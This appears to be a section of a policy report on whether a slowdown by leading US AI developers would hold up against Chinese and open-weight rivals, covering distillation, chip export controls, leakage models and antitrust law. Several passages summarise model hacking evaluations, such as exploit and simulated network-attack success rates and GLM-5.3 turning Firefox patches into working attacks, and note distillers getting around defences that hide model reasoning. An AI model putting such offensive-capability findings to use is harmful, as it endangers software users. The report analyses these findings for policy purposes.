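Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights soon afterwards. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then the leading American models, in tests of front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see). Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world that month, behind the same two models. By mid-September, newer closed models had pushed it to ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

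The Axios headline was overstated even in July. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* notes that K3 generally scored below Fable 5 in the benchmarks Moonshot itself published. In *On Kimi K3*, the newsletter writer Zvi judged K3 to be at least four months behind the closed frontier and guessed six. He thought it probably did better on benchmarks than in ordinary use.

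K3 was much weaker at hacking. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) tested it jointly a week after its release, using 41 known flaws in the software Chrome uses to run web pages' code. K3 scored 32 per cent. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the best American models averaged 76 per cent with their outer filters switched off to measure their full ability. K3 never gained full control of the target program, while the best American models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders, and the institutes called the results preliminary.

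The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain the uneven results. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would see few examples of advanced hacking. This is plausible for K3 but hard to apply to Chinese models in general, because CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in hacking than overall. Moonshot may instead have put less effort into hacking.

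Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August, became the strongest open-weight model for hacking. In a joint report published in November by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), two congressional committees argued that a six-month lag no longer holds in cybersecurity. They cited an American developer's finding that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete exploits (working attacks on software flaws) about as well as Mythos Preview, a model from five months earlier. The developer judged one skill, while Epoch AI's figure of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 comes from a broader index, so the two findings conflict less than the committees' language suggests. A model behind the frontier can also do harm. Epoch's researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

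### How followers keep up

ChinaTalk calls everything a follower gains from trailing a leader "drafting", as when a cyclist saves effort by riding behind another. Distillation is probably the largest part of this gain. The follower sends the stronger model millions of questions and trains on the answers and any visible reasoning, so it doesn't have to find the solutions itself.

Followers can also draft behind the leader without access to its model. Researchers read published papers and blog posts, and they hear about promising techniques from friends at other companies. A follower also avoids paying for the leader's failed experiments. Frontier laboratories pay a premium for new training data and reinforcement-learning environments (practice tasks with automatic scoring), but according to ChinaTalk, the sellers often offer the same material to others months later for far less.

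Developers behind the frontier still need chips, and American export controls limit what Chinese companies can get. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and produces a podcast, describes how these companies still get access to American chips. They buy permitted chips, including more than a million graphics cards this year that fall just under the export limits. Some smuggle restricted chips, but mainly they rent computing time in data centres abroad, especially in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data over the internet might have taken months.

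The US government has since tightened the rental rules, and Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Z.ai delayed releases because it had fewer advanced chips. Z.ai says it trained GLM-5.2 entirely on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, according to Hindustan Times. Both accounts could be true, since Z.ai's claim covers only that model.

### The allegations of illicit distillation

Developers often use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is about companies that use it to copy a competitor's model in violation of its terms of service, often through false accounts or resellers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Chinese companies of collecting about 16 million exchanges with Claude, and attributed about 13 million of them to the developer MiniMax. In September it attributed 151 million exchanges over three months to Alibaba, and accused Xiaomi of harvesting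 customers' coding sessions. On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA described such distillation as "aggressive, malicious and targeted", according to The Korea Times. The House Homeland Security Committee repeats the charge and concludes that much of China's apparent progress depends on such distillation.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable and of using restricted Nvidia chips. Fable 5 came out in June, less than seven weeks before K3, so Moonshot could have used its answers in the last stages of training but hardly throughout. Zvi calls K3 "somewhat distilled" and thinks its later training is closer to the frontier than its pre-training. His assessment is consistent with Moonshot using Fable late in training but doesn't prove that it did.

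Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia, Microsoft and the other companies behind July's open letter in favour of open weights defended distillation, comparing it to the way open-source programmers build on one another's work. They asked governments to act only against direct misappropriation.

The evidence for large-scale copying is fairly strong despite Anthropic's commercial interest, because the company can see the traffic on its own service and three government agencies support the general charge. The evidence about the effect of the copying is much weaker, because a count of exchanges shows how much a company collected but not how much its model improved.

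### The lag without drafting

ChinaTalk tried to estimate that effect in December 2026. It concluded that Chinese models were about 6 to 7 months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without drafting. The present lag comes mainly from Epoch. For the rest, ChinaTalk relied largely on the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, which reasoned as follows:

1. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power for AI as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad.
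2. Judging by how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months.
3. Distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months, an estimate that IFP based on limited evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments with distilling its R1 model.

A sixteenfold increase in computing power is four doublings, so each doubling is worth about 3.25 months. Recovering 6.5 months is therefore like having four times as many chips. 80,000 Hours makes this comparison too, but doesn't independently confirm the estimate, which it took from IFP.

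The remaining 6.5 months are close to the lag that Epoch measured, which gives the method some support. But ChinaTalk also believes that the closed laboratories' unreleased models add two months to their lead, and that other kinds of drafting save Chinese developers some time beyond the 6.5 months that distillation saves. Added to Epoch's seven months, these adjustments would put the lag without drafting above 15 months, so either the headline figure is too low or one of the inputs is too high. The calculation would also change if Chinese laboratories used their chips more efficiently than American laboratories do, but ChinaTalk doubts this, because laboratories with more computing power can run more experiments and so find more improvements. It seems safe to say that drafting saves Chinese developers several months, but it is much less certain that it halves their lag.

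New defences may provide a better test of how much distillation matters. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect attempts to extract it. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic reports early signs that this has cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, but expects them to find ways around it. Resellers in China still offer access to Claude, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Hiding the reasoning also does little to protect coding work, because the customer has to see the code and most of the model's actions. If distillation matters as much as IFP thinks and the new defences work, the lag should grow noticeably in 2027. The tighter rules on renting chips would also lengthen the lag, so it will be hard to tell the two effects apart.

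## How much could a slowdown achieve with open-weight developers outside it?

A slowdown loses part of its effect when developers outside it carry on. Economists call the same problem in climate policy leakage: one country taxes emissions, and some of its steelmaking moves to another that doesn't. For AI, leakage is the part of an intended delay that disappears because outsiders continue or speed up. Critics of Amodei's plan expect nearly all of the delay to disappear. Their argument runs as follows:

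1. The signatories slow down.
2. The outsiders keep their old pace.
3. The outsiders catch up within months.
4. The frontier then moves at the outsiders' pace, so the signatories have given up their lead for a short delay.

Leavy (2026) calls slowing down "an act of painful self-sabotage" in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, defended moving fast by saying that the US was "only six to nine months ahead of China", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Most people who make this argument are thinking of China and say little about open weights. Chinese and open-weight developers overlap heavily, but some conclusions depend on distinguishing between them.

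### How much the signatories have slowed

So far the signatories have hardly slowed. The White House accord sets no limit on pace. Anthropic's six-week delay is only partial. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continue there and make up for some of the delay. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. By that measure, the delay equals between an eighth and a quarter of the lead.

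The most advanced developer sets the frontier, so one company's delay does little to slow it if its rivals don't wait. Freedom Bunker notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

Amodei's proposed law would bind all the American laboratories, but its effect on their pace is hard to predict. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing power, but gives no values for them. If help from AI nearly doubles the speed at which Anthropic's models improve, as METR estimated in November, the extreme step of banning all such help would roughly halve the pace. The 60 to 90 day wait would slow it much less, because researchers could keep using older models in the meantime.

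### If outsiders keep their old pace

A small calculation with illustrative numbers shows what the critics have in mind. Suppose the signatories lead by L months and slow to a fraction s of their old pace, while outsiders continue as before. The lead shrinks by 1 − s months every month, and after t months:

delay to the frontier = the smaller of (1 − s) × t and L

If the signatories have a six-month lead and slow to half their old pace, outsiders who continue at the old pace catch up after 12 months. The frontier is then six months behind where it would have been. After that, the outsiders advance it at the old pace, so the delay stays at six months even if the signatories continue at half pace for a decade. A gentler slowdown, to four-fifths of the old pace, takes 30 months to reach the same limit.

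Amodei reasons in the same way. In a passage that Qian quotes, he writes that pacing among democracies is "limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes". On these assumptions, a six-month lead could not provide the extra year or two that he wants for studying alignment. Each month added to the lead would allow another month of slowdown, which is one reason he wants tighter chip controls as well. His company, Anthropic, argued for those controls in a post with two scenarios for 2028, in which the US keeps its advantage if it further restricts chips and distillation, and Chinese firms catch up if it does nothing.

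### If outsiders depend on the leaders

The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that outsiders would keep their old pace. Some of their speed comes from building on the leader's work, and they would have less to build on if the leader slowed down. MTS Live's *America First* makes this point about the idea of a capability race, arguing that if Chinese laboratories need American models to improve, they may be able to keep up but not take the lead.

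A second equation allows for this. Let g be the gap in months between signatories and outsiders. Let a be the pace that outsiders could sustain alone, as a fraction of the leaders' old pace, and let k be the extra speed they gain from drafting for each month they are behind. (A follower further behind has more to copy.) Then:

change in g per month = s − a − k × g

This example uses a = 0.7 and k = 0.05. These values are also illustrative, chosen so that the gap settles at a realistic six months when the signatories run at full pace: 1 − 0.7 − 0.05 × 6 = 0.

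If the signatories slow to 0.8, the gap shrinks towards two months and stays there. The outsiders have less to copy, so they end up at 0.8 as well, and the signatories can keep this up for years without losing the lead. If the signatories slow to 0.5, which is below what outsiders can manage alone, the outsiders catch up after about 18 months, and the frontier then moves at 0.7.

The table shows the position after two years under both sets of assumptions. The last column is for the case where the outsiders publish the weights of every model as soon as they finish it.

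| Signatories' pace | Outsiders | Delay to the frontier | Signatories' lead | Delay to the best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Keep their old pace | 4.8 months | 1.2 months | None |
| 0.8 | Depend on drafting | 4.8 months | 3.2 months | 2.0 months |
| 0.5 | Keep their old pace | 6 months | Lost in month 12 | None |
| 0.5 | Depend on drafting | 10.9 months | Lost in month 18 | 4.9 months |

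The signatories intended their half pace to cause a 12-month delay over the two years. Leakage removes half of that delay if outsiders keep their old pace, but less than a tenth if they depend on drafting. In the drafting case, the delay reaches a year after about 28 months and keeps growing without limit, because no developer can still move at the old pace.

By then, however, the outsiders have been ahead for more than nine months, and the signatories have gained little from slowing so much. If they had slowed only to 0.7, the outsiders' own pace, they would have kept a small lead indefinitely and still gained 3.6 months of delay a year. Slowing to 0.5 adds less than four months of delay in total, however long the slowdown lasts. The sensible lower limit for a partial slowdown is therefore the pace at which outsiders can advance alone, which matters more than the size of the current lead.

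### How fast outsiders could move alone

Nobody has measured that speed, but it depends heavily on chips. Since 19 November, the US Commerce Department has required a licence for foreign data centres that rent Chinese companies more than the equivalent of about 760 Nvidia H100s. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips supply a fifth of China's total AI computing power and a third of what is suitable for training the most advanced models. IFP puts rented chips at nearly a quarter and smuggled ones at another fifth, according to Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

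In ChinaTalk's model of the rule, every ten percentage points of rented computing power that the rule stops would set China's frontier computing back by a little over a month by the end of 2028. For the six-month delay in the title, the government would have to stop roughly half of the rented computing power. It is uncertain whether it will, because the rule exempts computers used only for recommending content, and smugglers have been good at finding intermediaries. The forecast is also for computing power, and the effect on capabilities should be smaller because developers who are behind can still learn from those ahead.

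Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but it may not appear until the first quarter of 2027 or later, according to a Reuters report that Lin relays in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. Lin also cites a person familiar with Moonshot, who said the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing. Mint expects Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance to suffer less, because they have stockpiles of Nvidia chips and income from other businesses. DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai have neither advantage, and those four are known mainly for open-weight models.

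The chip shortage may not last. Executives at Tencent and Alibaba expect Chinese laboratories to rely increasingly on domestic chips, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, and analysts who spoke to Lin think Huawei's systems could make up part of the shortfall by 2027. Developers outside the agreement could therefore slow down for a year or so and then regain their pace, in which case a slowdown among members that was safe in 2027 might be too deep by 2029.

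Qian examines three other resources that people expect to speed China up, and finds that none would matter much during a slowdown:

- Talent. At the end of 2025 DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff, and 87 of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions in 2025.
- Electricity. China generates about twice as much as the US, but power is no use to a developer without advanced chips to run on it.
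- Data. Laboratories in both countries begin with much the same text from the internet, and China's suppliers of specialised training data are less developed.

IFP's estimate of a 13-month lag without distillation suggests a less favourable possibility for the signatories. The estimate depends on the ratio of the two countries' computing power, so the lag would not widen if Chinese computing power grew as fast as American. Outsiders working without help would then advance as fast as the leaders did before the slowdown, and the drafting equation with a = 0.7 would be too optimistic. A slowdown would still gain more than six months, because outsiders would lose the help that keeps them so close, but it could not gain more than about 13 months, which is at the bottom of the range Amodei hopes for.

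### Measuring the help from drafting

The value of k is just as uncertain. A laboratory could measure part of it by training two copies of one base model, one with a stronger model's outputs and one without, and comparing the results. This would capture only the gains from distillation. Followers gain in other ways too, and researchers would have to estimate those gains by observing what happens to followers when the leaders share less.

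The current restrictions may make it possible to compare the effects of distillation and chip access. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, told Voice of America that defences against distillation would first affect the smaller updates between major releases, because developers use distilled data late in training. Limits on rented chips would mainly affect the long initial training of flagship models, he said in Lin's report. If updates slow down this winter while flagships appear on time, that would suggest that distillation helps developers a lot. If flagships are late while updates remain steady, that would point more to the importance of chips.

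According to thezvi in *AI #197*, OpenAI published the perplexity of its successive base models and suggested that this could help to pace frontier development. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. A base model is one that has finished pre-training but has not yet learned to act as an assistant. If every signatory published the figure, outsiders could see whether the companies had slowed down. Anyone could compute it for an open-weight developer that publishes its base models. However, the comparison would need the same hidden text for every model, and it would miss progress from later training. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that Qian cites, projected that this later training would use 55 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing by the end of 2026.

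### ChinaTalk's two scenarios

In December, ChinaTalk analyzed how two kinds of US-only slowdown would affect Chinese AI, and concluded that a slowdown is more compatible with keeping the American lead than many people think. If this is right, the US could regulate its own companies without first getting an agreement with China.

In one, the government limits either the laboratories' computing power or their use of AI to automate research. ChinaTalk expects this to remove much of the lead but probably not all of it. Capability rises by about the same amount each time computing power doubles, so a company that gives up a large share of its chips falls back less than one might expect. At the 3.25 months per doubling that IFP's figures imply, a laboratory that gave up half its computing power would lose a little over three months, and one that gave up three-quarters would lose six and a half.

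If halving a laboratory's computing power shortens its lead by only three months, it also delays the frontier by only three months, unless the cap tightens over time relative to what the laboratory would otherwise have bought. Restrictions on automated research might delay it more, particularly if METR is right about how much AI now contributes to research.

In the other scenario, laboratories build at full speed but test new models for longer before releasing them. Capabilities inside the laboratory keep growing, so this isn't strictly pacing. ChinaTalk supposes that drafting is worth six months to Chinese developers. If American companies then wait an extra six months before each release, Chinese developers lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the real gap stays about the same or widens.

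The drafting equation gives a similar result if outsiders learn only from released models. During the first six months, no new American model appears, and outsiders come within a month of the best one on sale. After releases resume, outsiders gradually fall back to six months behind the released models, which are six months behind the laboratories' internal ones. Their gap with the laboratories' internal models therefore grows from 6 months towards 12, but this takes years.

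This assumes that unreleased models stay secret, but staff can move between companies and spies may steal weights before a model is released. It also assumes that the delay applies to every American laboratory. When Anthropic delayed Mythos by four months, for example, it presumably lost ground mainly to American rivals, which had strong models of their own and did not need to copy it. If only some signatories delayed, they would lose customers, while followers could still copy another leader.

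### Forethought's argument from computing power

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research nonprofit Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that the US lead over China in computing power is more important than the closely watched gap of a few months between their best models. He puts the computing advantage at about nine to one. He defines pacing as running research and development below its maximum speed while continuing to deploy AI. He assumes that pacing has safety benefits and considers only whether the US can accept the drawbacks.

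Parrack's central claim is that as AI does more of the work of AI research, a laboratory with more chips can do research faster, because it can run more automated researchers and experiments at once. Research doesn't divide perfectly among many workers, so the gain in speed is smaller than the advantage in chips. He estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. That is close to the 1.87 times expected if research speed grew with the square root of computing power.

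He suggests that American developers could set their research spending at, say, twice China's and use the rest of their chips for safety and security. If a laboratory limited its research spending to twice its counterpart's, the square-root rule implies that it would move at about three-quarters of its full pace, still 1.4 times as fast as the other. This would free more than 40 per cent of its computing power.

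In the drafting equation, a Chinese laboratory 1/1.9 times as fast has an a of about 0.53. To keep the gap at six months at full pace, k must be about 0.08. Signatories at half pace would then stay ahead for about three years, twice as long as with a = 0.7. Whether a deep slowdown is reckless or tolerable therefore depends on a fairly small difference in a, which has not been measured.

Parrack has two further arguments for pacing. First, hurrying can cause its own delays. OpenAI lost weeks or months in 2026 to forced pauses and a cancelled release, so a steadier pace might be no slower. Second, a lead is worth little if another state can steal it overnight, and the laboratories need time to secure their weights and research secrets.

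He also argues that if the research advantage disappeared and both countries had equally good models, the US could still run nine times as many AI workers as China, including AI defenders against cyberattacks. He calls nine a kind of floor. If China put half its computing into research and an American laboratory matched that amount, the US would have about 17 times as much computing left for deployment as China. That ratio is right if American companies together use only as much computing for research as China does. If four of them each matched China's amount, the ratio would fall to 14, which hardly weakens his argument.

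The nine-to-one figure is about right, but the ratio depends on what one counts. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave the US 77 per cent of total capacity and China 12, a ratio of about six. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the ratio at ten and growing. IFP's ratio for the top laboratories is 16, while Parrack's for one laboratory and its counterpart is 3.5. The choice of counterpart probably explains some of this difference. ByteDance has a great many chips, but MiniMax and Z.ai together spent less than a tenth as much on computing in 2025 as Anthropic did, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

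Parrack considers three ways his argument could fail: China might pool its computing power when American companies can't, export controls might collapse, or the US might lose its lead by accident. Pooling seems the most serious. If an American laboratory had 3.5 times as many chips as each of four equal Chinese laboratories, the four combined would have slightly more than the American one. American companies would need permission under antitrust law to do the same, and Amodei's plan requires such permission anyway. The argument also depends on how well export controls are enforced, which nobody has yet seen under the November rule.

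### Whether outsiders would push the frontier

A developer that can overtake the leader may not want to spend what it takes to lead. In April Chan told the House select committee on China that Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through manufacturing, health care, government and the military, rather than aim for artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can). A follower can do that more cheaply with models slightly behind the frontier. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also doubts that China would push the frontier very far if the US slowed down, and considers the worry manageable.

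The laboratories have their own ambitions, however. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that his company's goal is artificial general intelligence. When Elon Musk predicted in June that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable in early 2027, Tang Jie of Z.ai replied that it "won't take that long", according to Mint. Government priorities can also change once the lead is within reach. It would be unwise to plan a slowdown on the assumption that outsiders will stop when they catch up. But moving ahead is harder for a developer that has been following, because it then has to pay for its own failed experiments.

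### What openness changes

Neither calculation depends on whether the outsiders publish their weights. A closed outsider that keeps its old pace weakens a slowdown of the frontier just as an open one does. ByteDance keeps its main models closed and has more chips than any of the small open-weight laboratories. Amazon is also a closed outsider and, as an American company, is not constrained by export controls. An agreement that included Moonshot and DeepSeek but not ByteDance and Amazon would still be weakened by development outside it.

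If an outsider takes the lead and publishes its model's weights, the signatories can download the model and run it on their larger stock of chips, so they are behind only until it is published. Other outsiders can build on it too, which speeds up all the developers who haven't agreed to slow down. If the outsider keeps its weights private, the signatories have to catch up by other means. Developers that take the lead have reason to stop publishing, as Meta did with its strongest models, so the signatories can't count on being able to download the next leading model.

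Open weights also make a slowdown easier to manage. The signatories need to know how far behind them the developers outside the agreement are, and anyone can test a published model, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. A closed rival may keep its best model inside the company for months, where outsiders can't test it.

A slowdown among the signatories delays the first model with a dangerous capability, but everyone can use that capability without filters or records only once somebody publishes weights at that level. If outsiders keep their old pace, as the critics assume, the slowdown does not delay that release at all. It gives researchers more time to study strong models inside the laboratories, but it shortens the interval between the first closed model with the capability and the first open one, which defenders use to fix software and prepare.

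If outsiders depend on drafting, a slowdown also delays wide access, but only by two months after two years at four-fifths pace. Holding back releases would delay it more. With the same values of a and k, a six-month hold on closed models delays the best open-weight model by about four months after two years and eventually by the full six. A government therefore has more reason to slow development if it is worried mainly about accidents inside laboratories, such as the attack on Hugging Face, and more reason to hold back releases if it is worried mainly about misuse of downloaded models.

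Whether developers outside the slowdown keep publishing their weights is also a political decision. In a July Trivium China episode of the Sinica Podcast, the hosts described both governments as increasingly likely to restrict Chinese models abroad, even as Xi Jinping reaffirmed China's support for open-source AI in a speech at the World AI Conference. If Beijing stopped its companies from publishing, that would delay wide access without slowing the race for the frontier. Leavy argues that Amodei's plan would leave China with the leading open-weight model, which he considers a prize in itself because other countries build on it.

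A later agreement can't undo publication. If outsiders joined after two years, all developers could stop training stronger models on the same day, and closed developers could withdraw their existing models. But people would still have all the weights published before then, and could keep improving those models through fine-tuning and better tools. The agreement therefore couldn't reduce widely available capabilities below those of the best model already published.

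## Why would signatories keep an agreement their open-weight rivals have not joined?

A developer that slows down bears the whole burden of doing so, but everyone shares the benefit, including rivals that carry on. The laboratory employees who signed July's statement acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", a phrase that plaintiffs later used in a lawsuit against four of the companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. No court will enforce a purely voluntary agreement, so it lasts only while each signatory prefers to stay in it.

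### When a voluntary pact is stable

Economists first studied this problem in cartels. Producers in a cartel hold back output to raise the price, and outsiders can sell as much as they like at the higher price. In *On the Stability of Collusive Price Leadership* (1983), Claude d'Aspremont and colleagues called a cartel stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Scott Barrett applied the same test to environmental treaties in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), since no court can force a country to stay in one.

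A simplified version of Barrett's model shows how the test works. Suppose there are ten identical developers. Each one that restrains itself gives every developer, itself included, a benefit of 1 in safety, and loses 3.5 in business. If the pact has k members:

member's payoff = k − 3.5

outsider's payoff = k

Without a pact, everyone gets 0.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | Would a member leave? |
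|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.5 | 3 | Yes, because the pact costs more than it brings |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | No, because the pact would end and it would get 0 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 | Yes, because four would carry on and it would get 4 |
| 10 | 6.5 | None left outside | Yes, because nine would carry on and it would get 9 |

A pact of four is stable. If one member left, the other three would each get −0.5, so they would abandon the pact too. No outsider wants to join, because it already gets 4 and would get only 1.5 as the fifth member. The ten developers would gain 65 in total if they all restrained themselves, compared with only 26 under the pact of four.

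Now suppose cheap open-weight models win over more of a member's customers, so that restraint costs 4.5. Each of the four members then loses 0.5, and the pact collapses unless a fifth developer joins, which would make it stable again. Each outsider would prefer that another developer join instead.

Barrett found that an agreement can attract many members when cooperation gains them little, but tends to stay small when it would gain them a lot. In the example, a pact of all ten developers would be stable if restraint cost each of them 9.5, but each would gain only 0.5 from it. If restraint cost 0.5, every developer would restrain itself without a pact. The White House accord is closer to this second case, since its signatories already did most of what they agreed to. Their signatures are therefore weak evidence that they would keep a promise that required a large sacrifice.

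The model leaves out several things. A leader's restraint matters more than a follower's, and if followers depend on the leader's advances, a leader that slows down slows some outsiders too. Developers who deal with each other for years can retaliate against one that leaves, but only if they can tell it has left, which is another use for embedded evaluators. The model also assumes that all developers value safety equally, but one that thinks the danger is imaginary gets nothing from the pact. Nor does the model include a penalty for staying out. Barrett later argued that the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals succeeded partly because its members restricted trade with non-members.

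Amodei believes that careful companies also benefit themselves. He writes that recruits often choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in the practice. His evidence is his own experience, mostly with hiring. In the example, a private benefit above 2.5 would be enough for a developer to restrain itself even if no others did. A good reputation may make up for the burden of admitting evaluators, but it is less likely to make up for a late product.

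### Commercial pressure from open-weight models

Any company with enough chips can host an open-weight model, so hosts compete on price and don't have to recover the cost of training. A closed developer has to fund its next model from what customers pay for the current one. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges the appeal of open-weight models, writing that they cost nothing "besides the compute needed to run them".

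Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reports, without giving figures, that many users have moved from expensive frontier models to cheaper options, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 on its low setting. It also lists Kimi K3 on its maximum setting among the expensive models, with Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so an open-weight model isn't always the cheap choice.

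Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek are popular with American businesses, especially startups, according to Mint's *Anthropic versus Nvidia differ on how to contain Chinese AI*. Uljan Sharka, who runs the Italian AI company Domyn, told Mint that companies don't want to depend on two or three suppliers. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, counts more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models. Downloads are a poor measure of lost sales because they are free and one user can download the same model many times.

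None of this shows that customers leave when a closed laboratory delays a release. A customer who needs the best model would probably go to another closed laboratory. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei says the American frontier laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, and Google claims first place on an index of coding agents for its Gemini 4 Neon, released in November. Open-weight models probably take business more slowly. A closed laboratory can charge more because its model is better, and each month of delay gives cheaper models time to get closer to the one it is still selling.

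Anthropic may soon find out how much business it loses by holding back. Freedom Bunker reports that, besides delaying training, the company has paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Its customer figures from the summer weeks when Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were unavailable would also be better evidence than anything above.

Investors add to the pressure. Anthropic and OpenAI filed confidentially for stock-market listings in the summer, at valuations of a trillion dollars or more, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. The American law firm Holland & Knight lists directors' duties to their companies among the legal risks of a pacing arrangement. Anthropic should have more freedom here than most companies because it is a public benefit corporation, whose directors may weigh other interests against profit.

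### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Some laboratories' safety policies depend on what their rivals do. Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if a model became too dangerous for its safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that unconditional promise. Anthropic would now delay a dangerous model if the company had a significant lead, but it does not promise to stop if a competitor is close behind.

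An open-weight release would rarely free Anthropic from that promise, because OpenAI and Google are usually closer competitors. A release like Kimi K3 could still matter if it showed that an outsider was closer than expected.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in the version of April 2025, deals with rivals' safeguards. Another developer might release a model with "High" or "Critical" capability, OpenAI's labels for abilities that could lead to severe harm, without comparable protections. OpenAI may then relax its own requirements in that area if it:

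- rigorously confirms what has happened;
- judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- publicly acknowledges the change;
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

An open-weight release could plausibly trigger this clause. Users can remove a downloaded model's safeguards, so those safeguards will hardly ever be comparable to OpenAI's, and OpenAI could test the model's abilities directly. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI began treating its leading models as High in biology as a precaution. Kimi K2.6 later scored slightly above GPT-5 on Epoch's general index, so an open-weight model may already have reached that level, although the index doesn't specifically test biology. The last condition would be easy to meet, because almost any filter is more protective than none.

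The condition on overall risk is harder to satisfy. OpenAI's newest model can do things that an older or weaker open model can't, so the open model's release would justify weaker safeguards only for abilities the two models share. The clause also concerns safeguards, so it would not excuse OpenAI from a promise to slow down. If a pacing agreement contained such an exit, any outsider could end the agreement by publishing a strong enough model. An exit that applied only when another member broke the agreement would instead help hold it together, because each member would know that breaking it would free the others.

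In its Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, points out that the Charter does not define such a project, so nobody can tell whether an open-weight developer would qualify. He adds that OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but would presumably need the rival's consent to assist it. The arrangement might then count as an agreement between competitors, which is a problem under American law.

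### Why competition law may forbid a slowdown

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts usually judge an agreement by the "rule of reason", weighing its benefits for competition against the harm. But if competitors agree to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output, courts normally treat the agreement as illegal in itself ("per se").

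Better models are part of an AI developer's output, so laboratories that agreed to improve their models more slowly would give customers less than competition would, even if they never discussed prices. A safety motive may not protect them under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had banned competitive bidding, arguing that it would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself could be the danger. The law firm Holland & Knight, which cites the case, advises laboratories to invest jointly in safety research while each sets its own timetable.

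Felstead compares four ways of pausing, which Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett set out in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023).

| Form | What developers do | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Each decides alone, perhaps under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | They sign a contract to pause when a member's model fails set tests | Considerable; a court may find it illegal per se |
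| Mutual auditor | Each contracts with the same auditor and pauses when any member's model fails | Uncertain; independent, objective tests help the case for the rule of reason |
| Legal requirement | They pause because a law requires it | None |

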